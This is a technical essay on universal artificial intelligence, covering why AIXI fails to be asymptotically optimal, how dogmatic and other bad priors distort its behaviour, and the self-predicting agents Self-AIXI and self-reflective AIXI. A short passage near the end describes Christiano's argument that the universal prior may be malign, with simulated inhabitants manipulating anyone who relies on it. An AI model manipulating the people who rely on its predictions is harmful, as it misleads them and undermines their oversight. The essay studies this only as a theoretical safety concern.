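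A variant of Hutter's heaven-and-hell example shows why the theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments. The original pair causes no difficulty, because no action after the first affects reward, so every policy then has a shortfall of zero. In the variant, the agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 and a gate it can enter at any time. The gate leads to heaven in environment $A$ and to hell in environment $B$. The two environments produce the same percepts until the agent enters the gate.

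| Policy from now on | Shortfall in $A$ | Shortfall in $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never enter | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin now: enter or stay out forever | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Waiting before entering also only changes how the loss is divided between the two environments, and the two shortfalls always add up to 0.5. So if the agent has stayed outside so far, every policy has a shortfall of at least 0.25 in at least one environment, however much time has passed. The class of all computable environments contains both $A$ and $B$, so it has no self-optimising policy. Hutter could apply the theorem only to narrower classes, such as ergodic Markov environments with finitely many states, where the agent's horizon must also grow.

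### Orseau's refutation

The gate example leaves open whether AIXI, acting on its own histories, might still do well on average in each computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter report that Hutter conjectured it would, meaning that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says the conjecture was about strong asymptotic optimality. Orseau's proof refutes the conjecture either way, because it rules out the weak version and therefore the strong one.

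The agent in the earlier example, which abandons an action that will start to yield reward at step 200, had a prior made up for that example. Orseau's result, by contrast, holds for every Bayes-optimal agent that gives positive weight to all computable environments. Leike presents the proof as follows.

In the environment $\mu$, the agent has two actions. Action $\beta$ gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the agent where it is. Action $\alpha$ sends the agent on a detour that gives no reward and then brings it back. A detour that starts at step $t$ lasts for an effective horizon with $\varepsilon = 1/t$, so only $1/t$ of the agent's remaining discount weight lies beyond it. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the detour takes 135 steps if it starts at step 1,000 and 270 steps if it starts at step 1,000,000. The best policy in $\mu$ is always to take $\beta$, which has value 0.5.

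Now suppose that AIXI acts in $\mu$ and takes $\alpha$ infinitely often. Whenever it sets out at step $t$, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$. By on-policy convergence, the value AIXI expects from its policy must approach the true value, so the value it expects at these steps must tend to zero.

But they can't. Since $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, its weight never falls below its starting weight $w(\mu)$. Always taking $\beta$ has value 0.5 in $\mu$, so its value in the mixture is at least $w(\mu)/2$. AIXI's policy has the highest value in the mixture, so its value is also at least $w(\mu)/2$. This contradiction shows that AIXI never takes $\alpha$ again after some step $t_0$.

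The last part of the proof uses a second environment, $\nu$, which is identical to $\mu$ up to step $t_0$. From then on, $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1 at every step in $\nu$. AIXI receives the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it makes the same choices and keeps taking $\beta$. It gets 0.5 at every step while the optimal policy gets 1, so its shortfall is exactly 0.5 from $t_0$ onwards and its average shortfall approaches 0.5. The environment $\nu$ is computable because it needs only the program for $\mu$, the number $t_0$ and a rule for what happens afterwards. AIXI has therefore given $\nu$ some weight from the start, but too little to make another detour worthwhile.

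The proof doesn't establish when AIXI stops exploring. If $\mu$ has weight $2^{-20}$, AIXI always expects at least about 0.0000005, and $1/t$ falls below that only after about two million steps. On-policy convergence has no fixed speed, so $t_0$ could be even later. It could also be much earlier, since the proof doesn't require AIXI to explore at all.

Orseau's proof uses discounting, not traps. The agent always comes back from the detour in $\mu$, and the assumption that it explores endlessly would make no sense if it couldn't. A detour of 270 steps is a tiny part of a life that has already lasted a million. It matters so much only because an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ gives those steps all but a millionth of the weight it places on future rewards. More patience doesn't help, because the length of the detour depends on the discount. With $\gamma = 0.999$ it would be about 13,800 steps. The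 conjecture would still fail if every environment with a trap were removed from AIXI's mixture, since $\mu$ and $\nu$ would both remain.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains AIXI's failure to converge by the possibility that its prior was badly chosen. Some priors do make AIXI behave far worse than others, but Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI fails in some environments under every prior; changing the prior only changes which ones. Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents choose between exploring and exploiting in a principled way. In the journal version, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau still considers AIXI's behaviour the most rational available.

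### Limits on every deterministic agent

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent with a deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. A policy is deterministic if the history fixes the next action. The result holds for any computable discount function.

The proof uses two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives 0. A strongly optimal agent may try down now and then, but its value must approach 0.5, so after some step $T$ it can no longer play down for long enough to use up a quarter of the remaining discount weight, which takes six steps in a row at $\gamma = 0.95$. The second environment is the same until $T$. After that, the sixth down in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. The agent never plays six in a row, so it sees no difference between the environments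 and gets a value of at most 0.5, whereas always playing down has a value of about 0.77. For any computable discount function, the same construction gives a lasting shortfall of at least 0.25.

A weakly optimal agent can keep exploring forever, as long as it explores more and more rarely. Whether this is enough exploration depends on the discount. With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. It usually acts as if it were in the first environment on a list that is consistent with its history, but at step $t$ it starts a burst of random actions with probability $1/t$. The bursts slowly get longer, reaching about 14 steps by the millionth step, so they eventually outlast any fixed horizon, but the share of time they take up tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter note that a suitable sequence of coin tosses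 fixed in advance would work as well.

This balance is impossible if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. With weights $1/(k(k+1))$, which are close to the $1/k^2$ that Legg and Hutter found appealing, an agent at step $t$ has half of its remaining weight on the steps from $t$ to $2t$. To explore for a substantial part of its horizon, it must therefore explore for as long as it has already been running. Suppose its usual action yields a reward of 0.5 and exploring yields 0.25. Lattimore and Hutter show that if the agent kept exploring for such long periods, its average value would fall short of the optimum by at least 1/64 infinitely often, so it must eventually stop. But then it falls short by at least 1/8 in an environment where exploring without a break from some $t$ to $2t$ would have unlocked a reward of 1 forever. No deterministic policy, computable or not, is therefore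 even weakly optimal with this discount. A more patient agent has more reason to explore but also needs to explore for longer, and here the second effect outweighs the first.

Lattimore and Hutter also consider removing the discount and limiting each environment's total reward to 1, as in the original Legg-Hutter score. All their impossibility results still hold in this setting, but their result that a weakly optimal agent exists does not.

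No computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy and 0 otherwise, so an agent following the policy gets no reward. The argument doesn't apply to AIXI, which is uncomputable. Lattimore and Hutter don't think the result should worry designers of real agents much, because the environment has to be about as complex as the agent and designed to work against it. They think the problem is more serious when the environment contains other agents that learn.

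### How randomised agents can be strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter summarise their work by saying that no agent can satisfy the strong version. Eight years later, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented an agent, Inq, that satisfies it in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that its horizon stays bounded. Both theorems are correct. Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function from histories to actions, which excludes policies that choose at random, as Inq's does.

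Randomizing helps because the shortfall is an expected value, calculated before the agent makes its next random choices. When a deterministic agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ is about to play down six times in the up-down environment, its history already determines all six moves, and its shortfall is at least 0.13. If this happens infinitely often, the shortfall can't go to zero. An agent that will play down only with some small probability has a small shortfall at that point, even if it then happens to play down.

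Cohen and colleagues give the example of exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. This probability goes to zero, but the agent still explores infinitely often. To keep making runs of six downs, the agent needs a probability that falls more slowly. Suppose it plays down with probability $1/\ln t$, with a fresh draw at each step. This probability is about 0.14 at step 1,000 and 0.07 at step 1,000,000, and the agent's shortfall is at most half of it. The chance of six downs in a row, roughly $(1/\ln t)^6$, falls so slowly that the chances add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many such runs. The step $T$ that the impossibility proof depends on therefore doesn't exist for this agent, and it will eventually find the hidden reward.

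The fresh draw at each step matters because an agent that tossed a coin once and then committed to six downs would have a large shortfall during the run. Thompson sampling, a randomised method, commits to a plan for a whole effective horizon. Leike shows that it fails the strong standard for this reason, although its expected shortfall goes to zero. Inq, by contrast, may abandon an expedition at any step. If the hypotheses of the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* include the truth, it meets a slightly looser standard, which requires its shortfall to eventually stay within a chosen $\varepsilon$.

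AIXI can't use chance in this way. A Bayes-optimal policy takes only actions with the highest value under its own mixture, so it can choose randomly only between actions tied for that value. After step $t_0$ in Orseau's environment, $\beta$ has a higher value than $\alpha$ under AIXI's mixture. Giving $\alpha$ even a one-in-a-million chance would lower the expected value, and the agent would no longer be Bayes-optimal.

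## How much depends on the agent's prior?

Orseau proved that AIXI fails in some environments whatever its prior, but his proof doesn't show how badly a particular prior can make it behave. AIXI's prior depends on its reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The choice of machine matters little in the long run for a predictor, but Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a bad choice can make AIXI, which also acts, follow almost any policy, including one that never explores. Their proof helped undermine Hutter's earlier optimality results.

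### Why a predictor can tolerate a bad machine

A machine is universal if it can run any other machine's programs once a fixed string of bits, called a compiler, is put in front of them. If the compiler for another machine has 100 bits, no string is more than 100 bits more complex on the universal machine than on the other one. The choice of universal machine can still greatly change the probability of a single string. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) shows this with a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no short program for the string and gives it a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Müller then defines a second machine that prints the string if the first bit of its program is 0 and otherwise runs the remaining bits on the ordinary machine. This machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability above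 one half.

A predictor recovers from such a bias. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that the priors of any two universal machines differ by at most constant factors, so theorists have treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and the paper does the same. On a computable sequence of zeros and ones, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most a small multiple of as many errors as there are bits in the shortest program for the sequence. If that program is seven bits longer on another machine, the limit rises by only a few errors. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, although computable approximations to them do not always converge.

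Changing the universal Turing machine that defines AIXI's prior changes the prior's weights by at most constant factors, but AIXI may never collect the data it would need to recover from a bad prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem, which would limit how much the choice of machine matters.

### The dogmatic prior

A universal mixture gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class. The weights can be extremely small, so it is easy to build strange universal mixtures from ordinary ones. For example, if we shrink all the weights of an ordinary mixture $\xi$ by the same factor and give most of the freed weight to a single environment, the result is still universal.

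Leike and Hutter use this to prove the dogmatic prior theorem. For any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ under which the next action of $\pi$ is the only optimal action after every history $h$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$ and $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) > \varepsilon$.

An agent that is Bayes-optimal under $\xi'$ keeps following $\pi$ as long as $\pi$ looks even slightly rewarding. To see how the proof works, let $\pi$ be the policy of always doing nothing and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

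The first step is to define an environment $\nu$ that copies the ordinary mixture until the agent departs from $\pi$, and then gives reward 0 forever:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h a_t) = \begin{cases} \xi(e_t \mid h a_t) & \text{if every action so far, including } a_t, \text{ follows } \pi,\\ 1 & \text{if some action departed from } \pi \text{ and } e_t = (0,0),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The percept $(0,0)$ is a blank observation with a reward of 0. Hutter's class contains $\nu$ because $\pi$ is computable and the class contains the mixture $\xi$ itself.

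The second step is to build the new mixture:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005. They don't add up to 1, but only their ratio, 100 to 1, matters. Every environment still has at least 0.005 times its old weight, so $\xi'$ is universal.

Next, consider what the agent learns while it does nothing. Write $\nu(h)$ for the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percepts in $h$, given the actions. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$, so by Bayes's rule the weight of $\nu$ is

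$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\nu(h)}{\frac{1}{2}\nu(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, this is about 0.9901, which leaves about 0.0099 for $\xi$. These weights are the same after ten steps as after ten million.

The last step compares the two options. If the agent keeps following $\pi$, it expects at least $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ agree about that policy. If it departs, it expects 0 from $\nu$ and at most 1 from $\xi$. Therefore

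$$\text{value of following } \pi \;\ge\; V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) \;>\; \varepsilon \;>\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;\ge\; \text{value of departing}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, departing is worth at most 0.0099, even if under $\xi$ it is certain to lead to heaven. If doing nothing yields 0.02, the agent does nothing. This is the earlier choice between a known action and an untried one, with $q$ at most 0.0099.

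Leike's thesis proves a version in which each environment $\nu$ has a double that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ and sends the agent to hell if it deviates. Leike gives the doubles $1-\varepsilon$ of the prior and the originals $\varepsilon$. This version also works for classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture.

A dogmatic prior can restrict AIXI's behavior even when the true environment is harmless. It can keep AIXI pulling one arm of a bandit or repeating any loop of actions, as long as the expected reward stays above $\varepsilon$. It can also make AIXI do badly at a task in which it has nothing left to learn. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. The reward reveals the true bit even after a wrong guess, so the ordinary mixture can learn the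 sequence. But with a dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI keeps giving wrong answers, because it believes that answering correctly when $\pi$ would not leads to hell. It earns an average of one third per step, less than the one half it would earn by guessing at random.

### When the agent breaks away

The theorem no longer applies once $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ falls to $\varepsilon$ or below. The agent then has little to lose by departing from $\pi$, so even a small chance that $\nu$ is wrong can make departing worthwhile. If AIXI departs and receives even one percept other than $(0,0)$, the weight of $\nu$ falls to zero, and AIXI then acts as it would have with the ordinary mixture.

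An operator might try to force this test by giving the agent no reward until it does something else. A participant in *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a LessWrong discussion of the theorem, thought this would eventually work, but pointed out that for very small $\varepsilon$ an occasional accidental reward could keep the agent following $\pi$. For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, $\gamma = 0.999$, and following $\pi$ yields a reward of 1 only once every thousand steps. The true value of $\pi$ then never falls below about 0.0006, hundreds of times $\varepsilon$.

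Short-sightedness can protect an agent from the dogma. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict sequences if it considers only the next reward, since it is then "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". In the bit-prediction task, such an agent expects almost no reward from $\pi$ when $\pi$ is about to guess wrong, so it has no reason to follow $\pi$ there. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent also counts later correct guesses, and the value of $\pi$ never falls below about 0.32. Looking further ahead strengthens the dogma here because the agent has more future reward to lose.

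### An agent with the highest score that never explores

The Legg-Hutter score also depends on the universal Turing machine. When the score is computed with the mixture $\xi$, AIXI with the same mixture scores highest, and an agent that minimises expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister, scores lowest. Both scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the mixture contains an environment that always gives reward 1 and one that always gives reward 0.

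To compare scores under different priors, Leike and Hutter first show that AIXI can imitate any computable policy $\pi$ almost perfectly. With $\gamma = 0.95$, rewards after the first 90 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight. Since there are finitely many possible histories of that length, and $\pi$ has a positive value in the mixture after each of them, some $\varepsilon > 0$ is smaller than all of these values. With the dogmatic prior for this $\varepsilon$, AIXI follows $\pi$ for at least 90 steps, so its value differs from that of $\pi$ by less than 0.01 in every environment.

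The first of three consequences for the score is that some AIXIs score close to the minimum. The policy that minimizes the score is uncomputable, but a table of its actions after every possible history of the first 90 steps is finite, so a computable policy can copy them. A dogmatic prior can then make AIXI imitate that computable policy. So for any mixture $\xi$ used for scoring, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ such that AIXI with $\xi'$ scores arbitrarily close to the minimum.

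AIXI can also score poorly if its prior stays the same but the mixture used for scoring changes. Suppose AIXI's first action is $a_1$, and the scoring mixture gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment in which $a_1$ leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while a policy that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99.

Every computable policy scores close to the maximum under some universal mixture. For example, if the score uses a dogmatic prior for doing nothing, AIXI with that same prior scores highest, and doing nothing scores within any chosen margin of it.

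These results explain how an agent can get the highest score without ever exploring. Suppose the agent and the score both use the dogmatic mixture for doing nothing, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the weights rescaled to add up to 1. If doing nothing has value 0.3 in the ordinary mixture, it scores 0.3, while any policy that starts with another action scores at most 0.0099. Exploring scores low because 99% of the weight belongs to an environment in which exploring is fatal. AIXI is the best agent by this measure, and it does nothing as long as it expects that to be worth more than 0.01.

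Leike therefore calls AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike seriously doubts this, because he thinks every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the prior.

### Pareto optimality and the indifference prior

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result does not depend on the prior. However, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

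Take any policy $\pi$, and suppose a rival policy does better in some environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Another environment can reproduce this history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise, so the rival does worse there. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including AIXI and an agent that deliberately answers every question wrongly.

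The indifference prior makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Every program on the new machine starts with $m$ extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions. If there are two actions, a 1 swaps them at the corresponding step and a 0 leaves them alone. All scrambles are equally likely, so both actions have the same expected consequences. Finding out how the machine scrambled earlier actions doesn't help, because each step has its own bit. The construction fails if one extends the agent's lifetime without changing the machine.

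Leike adds a third bad prior, the Gödel prior, which affects AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI. AIXItl uses a policy only if it can prove that the policy does not overestimate its own value. Leike defines a machine that would output an impossibly high value if a certain computation stopped. The computation never stops, so the machine works exactly like an ordinary one. But the formal system in which AIXItl searches for proofs cannot prove that the computation never stops, so AIXItl approves no policy and never acts.

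### Some universal priors and all universal priors

The dogmatic prior theorem applies only to some universal priors, so it does not show that AIXI with an ordinary prior will refuse to explore or will do badly in a typical environment. Orseau's theorem, on-policy convergence and the triviality of Pareto optimality hold for all universal priors.

According to *Realism about the external world*, theorists in this field prove only what is true for every universal machine. By that standard, they can't say that AIXI is dogmatic or that it explores sensibly. Leike and Hutter asked whether AIXI at least succeeds in easier settings, such as bandits and Markov environments without traps. They concluded that no one can guarantee this without further assumptions about the prior, because AIXI's mixture contains traps even if the real environment has none.

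### Are such priors unnatural?

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose a machine built to punish departures from one policy. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines should count as unnatural, but it is hard to define "natural" without simply listing the machines one dislikes.

One proposal is to require short compilers between the machine and some ordinary reference machine $U$, in both directions. This excludes Müller's second machine, which can run ordinary programs after one extra bit but needs about a million bits to describe to an ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter give these upper limits for their own machines, where $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on itself:

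| Prior | Bits needed to run the bad machine on $U$ | Bits needed to run $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ plus a constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior for $\pi$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ plus a constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

By this test, the indifference prior looks unnatural for a long-lived agent, since a lifetime of a million steps needs a million bits. The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. The second compiler needs only 7 bits when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and 20 when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. The first compiler is long if $\pi$ is complicated, but "do nothing" is about as simple as a policy can be. So the test can exclude dogmas about complicated policies, but a dogma against ever exploring may well pass. The same 7 bits that would cause a predictor to make a few errors can make an agent lose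 all the reward it could have earned by exploring.

Leike and Hutter have a more general objection to the test, which is that somebody still has to choose $U$.

Müller had tried to avoid that choice by ranking machines by how easily other machines can emulate them, since he expected unnatural machines to be hard to emulate. His method uses a random walk that starts at some universal machine, which receives random bits. After each bit, the machine behaves like a possibly different machine, and the walk moves there, leaving out moves to machines that are not universal. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share could measure how natural the machine is.

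Müller proved that no such shares exist for the set of all universal machines. He constructed an endless chain of machines, each of which almost always leads to the next, so the walk may never return to its start. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine emulates many slightly modified copies of itself. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but then one has to choose the set. Any suitable set has an equally suitable counterpart in which the names of the machines' outputs are swapped, and nothing in the mathematics favours one naming over the other. Müller argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for this reason.

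Ordinary machines are not necessarily dangerous. Participants in the *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* discussion guessed that the problem would not arise with a common programming language such as C++, with nothing strange added, but they admitted that this was an unproven instinct.

### Is the refusal a defect?

Cole Wyeth, who researches the theory of AIXI, defends it in *responses to all criticisms of aixi* while leaving open whether some machines are more natural than others. He argues that the choice of machine encodes knowledge, because which concepts are simple depends on the language used to express them. No prior therefore represents pure ignorance, and he isn't surprised that an agent with bad initial knowledge acts badly. He considers it reasonable for an agent not to explore when the risk seems too great, and thinks one can't expect more from a general agent.

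Wyeth also points out that people can correct AIXI's misconceptions by giving it a suitable history, instead of leaving it to discover the effects of its actions itself. One recorded departure without punishment is enough to refute the dogmatic environment $\nu$. But it is easy to design a prior that resists this correction. If $\nu$ punishes only departures after step 1,000,000, no history that ends earlier contains evidence against it. This change adds just a few bits to $\nu$'s program, and the proof still works from that step on.

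Participants in the forum discussion had a similar disagreement. One suggested a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try many actions, after which all universal priors should give similar results. Another asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough. The agent's prior might give a large weight to an environment just like ours except that blowing up the sun has wonderful consequences, and no acceptable training would test that. This participant thought that an agent with a good prior will explore sensibly without being forced, and that forced exploration may not be enough if the prior is bad.

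Wyeth has since called the original title of his defence, which promised rebuttals to nearly all criticisms of AIXI, a drastic overstatement. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. One of them comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that the universal prior may be "malign". Some short programs simulate whole universes, whose inhabitants might try to manipulate anyone who relies on the universal prior for predictions. If so, an ordinary machine could produce a harmful prior even if nobody designed it to be harmful.

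Wyeth used to reject this argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he explains that he had expected the universal prior's credences to match reality, so that if it gave such a simulation significant weight, people should too. He now considers the argument plausible, but calls it an "unnecessarily complicated example of the fact that bad priors can prevent exploration".

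## Why would an agent that doubts its own future actions fail to explore?

A bad prior about the world can prevent exploration, but so can an agent's doubt about its own future actions, even if it knows exactly how its environment works. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, illustrates this with a case he calls "sink or swim", which he credits to the pseudonymous writer Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another, but drowning would be far worse than staying. It is an excellent swimmer and could easily cross, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

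The best plan is to jump in and swim. But this agent predicts its later actions instead of planning them, just as it would predict the weather, and it isn't sure that it will swim.

### Sink or swim in numbers

Suppose staying has value 0.5, reaching the other island has value 1 and drowning has value 0, and ignore the slight discounting during the crossing. The agent's self-model is its probability distribution over its own future actions. If the self-model gives probability $s$ to swimming once the agent is in the water, jumping has value

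$$s \times 1 + (1-s) \times 0 = s,$$

so the agent jumps only if $s$ is above 0.5. With $s = 0.4$, it stays on the island.

AIXI would jump. It assumes that it will make the choice in the water itself and take the better of the two actions, so jumping has value $\max(1, 0) = 1$.

The first agent's doubt is unfounded. If a wave swept it into the sea, it would compare swimming, with value 1, to sinking, with value 0, and it would swim. But on the shore, it relies on an incorrect forecast of that choice.

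Even slight doubts can keep the agent ashore if the crossing requires many decisions. Suppose it takes 14 strokes, and before each one the self-model assigns probability 0.95 to swimming on and 0.05 to sinking. Jumping in then has value $0.95^{14}$, or about 0.488, so the agent stays. Once in the water, it would swim on every time, because that always has more value than sinking, which has none.

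Planning a little further ahead can remove some of this doubt. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes k-step planning, in which the agent chooses the best next $k$ actions and uses the self-model to predict all later ones. With $k = 2$, the agent chooses both the jump and the first stroke. The self-model predicts the other 13 strokes, and $0.95^{13}$ is about 0.513, so the agent jumps. If the crossing took 15 strokes, the agent would again not jump.

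### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent of this kind in 2023 and named it Self-AIXI. It has two separate mixtures. The first, $\xi$, is a mixture over environments like AIXI's. The second, $\zeta$, is a mixture over the policies that the agent might itself be following:

$$\zeta(a_t \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a_t \mid h)$$

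Here $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ is the agent's credence that its own policy is $\pi$. The agent updates both mixtures by Bayes's rule, but percepts change only the environment weights, and actions change only the policy weights.

Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest predicted value:

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts, in an environment that behaves as $\xi$ predicts. Self-AIXI chooses only one action at a time, but it counts rewards from the whole future.

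One detail of this definition affects whether the agent explores. Wyeth notes that Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the agent should treat the action it is considering as evidence about its own policy. Suppose the agent on the island thinks it might be following one of three policies:

| Possible policy | Credence | On the shore | In the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homebody | 0.5 | Never jumps | Swims |
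| Swimmer | 0.2 | Jumps half of the time | Swims |
| Sinker | 0.3 | Jumps half of the time | Sinks |

If the agent uses its current credences, it expects to swim with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so it jumps. If it first considers what jumping would reveal about itself, it rules out being a homebody, since a homebody never jumps. The odds of being a swimmer rather than a sinker are two to three, so the probability of swimming is 0.4 and the agent stays.

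The first method is a form of causal decision theory, which considers only the effects of an action. The second is a form of evidential decision theory, which also considers what the action would be evidence of. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues think that Catt and colleagues probably intended the second, and Wyeth uses it too.

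With the second method, staying ashore never resolves the agent's doubt. Each step on the shore makes the homebody more likely, but that step had probability one half under both the swimmer and the sinker, so the odds between them remain two to three. The agent becomes nearly certain, correctly, that it never jumps, but the value it assigns to jumping stays at 0.4.

### Replacing planning with prediction

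AIXI doesn't have this problem, but Catt and colleagues wanted to avoid the computation that planning requires, so they built an agent that predicts its own actions. With only two actions and two possible percepts, there are over a million possible histories of the next ten steps. A pure planner searches these histories, takes one action, receives a percept and starts searching again. They call this wasteful because the agent throws away the work from the previous step.

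Practical systems already save some of this work. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, searches ahead for good moves and trains a neural network to predict which moves the search will select. The network then guides later searches. This technique, called distillation, works well, but Catt and colleagues thought there was little theory to explain when it leads to optimal behaviour. Self-AIXI takes distillation to the extreme by predicting all its later moves instead of searching for them. It only has to estimate how well its predicted behaviour would do after each available action, which is usually easier than estimating how well the best possible behaviour would do.

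The self-model can improve with experience. Self-AIXI chooses an action that is, by its own estimate, at least as good as the average action its self-model predicted. This action becomes part of the history, so the self-model learns to predict choices of that quality, and the agent bases its next choice on a better forecast. Catt and colleagues used this idea to prove that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's performance, given an assumption about actions it doesn't take. Wyeth gives sink or swim as a case where that assumption fails.

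Catt and colleagues also compared simple approximations of the two agents in five small environments. Self-AIXI's approximation did better than AIXI's in three and equally well in the other two. Neither Self-AIXI nor AIXI itself can be built, since both use a mixture over all computable environments.

Wyeth and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI may describe how people plan. Someone who decides to get up early every day for a month may not be sure they will do it, and might sensibly consider that doubt before paying for a month of morning classes.

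### When an agent's actions go wrong

Wyeth is interested in self-prediction for a different reason. Agents in the real world run on hardware that can fail, which AIXI's theory doesn't account for. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The game can affect what the player sees, but it can't change how the player makes decisions. The theory likewise assumes that nothing in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy.

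Wyeth's example, which Samuel Alexander suggested, is a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. Wyeth calls this "action corruption", meaning that the action that occurs is not the one the agent chose.

Suppose cleaning the safe rooms has value 0.5. Entering a radioactive room has value 0.9 if the robot works properly there and 0.1 if it misbehaves, and it misbehaves three times out of four. AIXI would plan to enter and work properly, expecting a value of 0.9. It would make the same plan after each failure, because it assumes it can choose its future actions. Self-AIXI's self-model can learn from the failures to predict that the robot will misbehave in such rooms three times out of four. The value of entering then falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is less than 0.5, so the robot stays out.

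Nate Soares had earlier criticised AIXI with a similar example called the Heating Up game. An agent can take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long computation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argued that AIXI could not account for this danger because it doesn't model itself as a piece of hardware. Wyeth disagrees, arguing that an approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn which of them lead to heat. He thinks a better example would have the heat disrupt the agent's own decisions, which AIXI would not learn to predict because it plans its decisions instead of predicting them.

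Wyeth and Hutter also devised an alternative to self-prediction, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. At each step, this agent works out which actions it would have chosen in the past and attributes any difference from the actions actually taken to the environment. If a fault always swaps two actions, it can compensate by choosing one when it wants the other. A self-predicting agent instead selects the action it wants to occur. Wyeth considers this reasonable, because a decision theory is meant to specify what an agent should do when it is in control.

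### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth doesn't think Self-AIXI makes much sense as a theory of embedded agents, which are part of the world they act in. Self-AIXI has separate mixtures for the agent and the environment, so it treats them as different things from the start. His own version, self-reflective AIXI, has a single mixture that predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Each hypothesis in that mixture describes a world that contains the agent.

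Like Self-AIXI, the agent chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones. Wyeth finds this natural for an agent that is uncertain about its future actions, and the approach avoids assuming that the agent will always control them.

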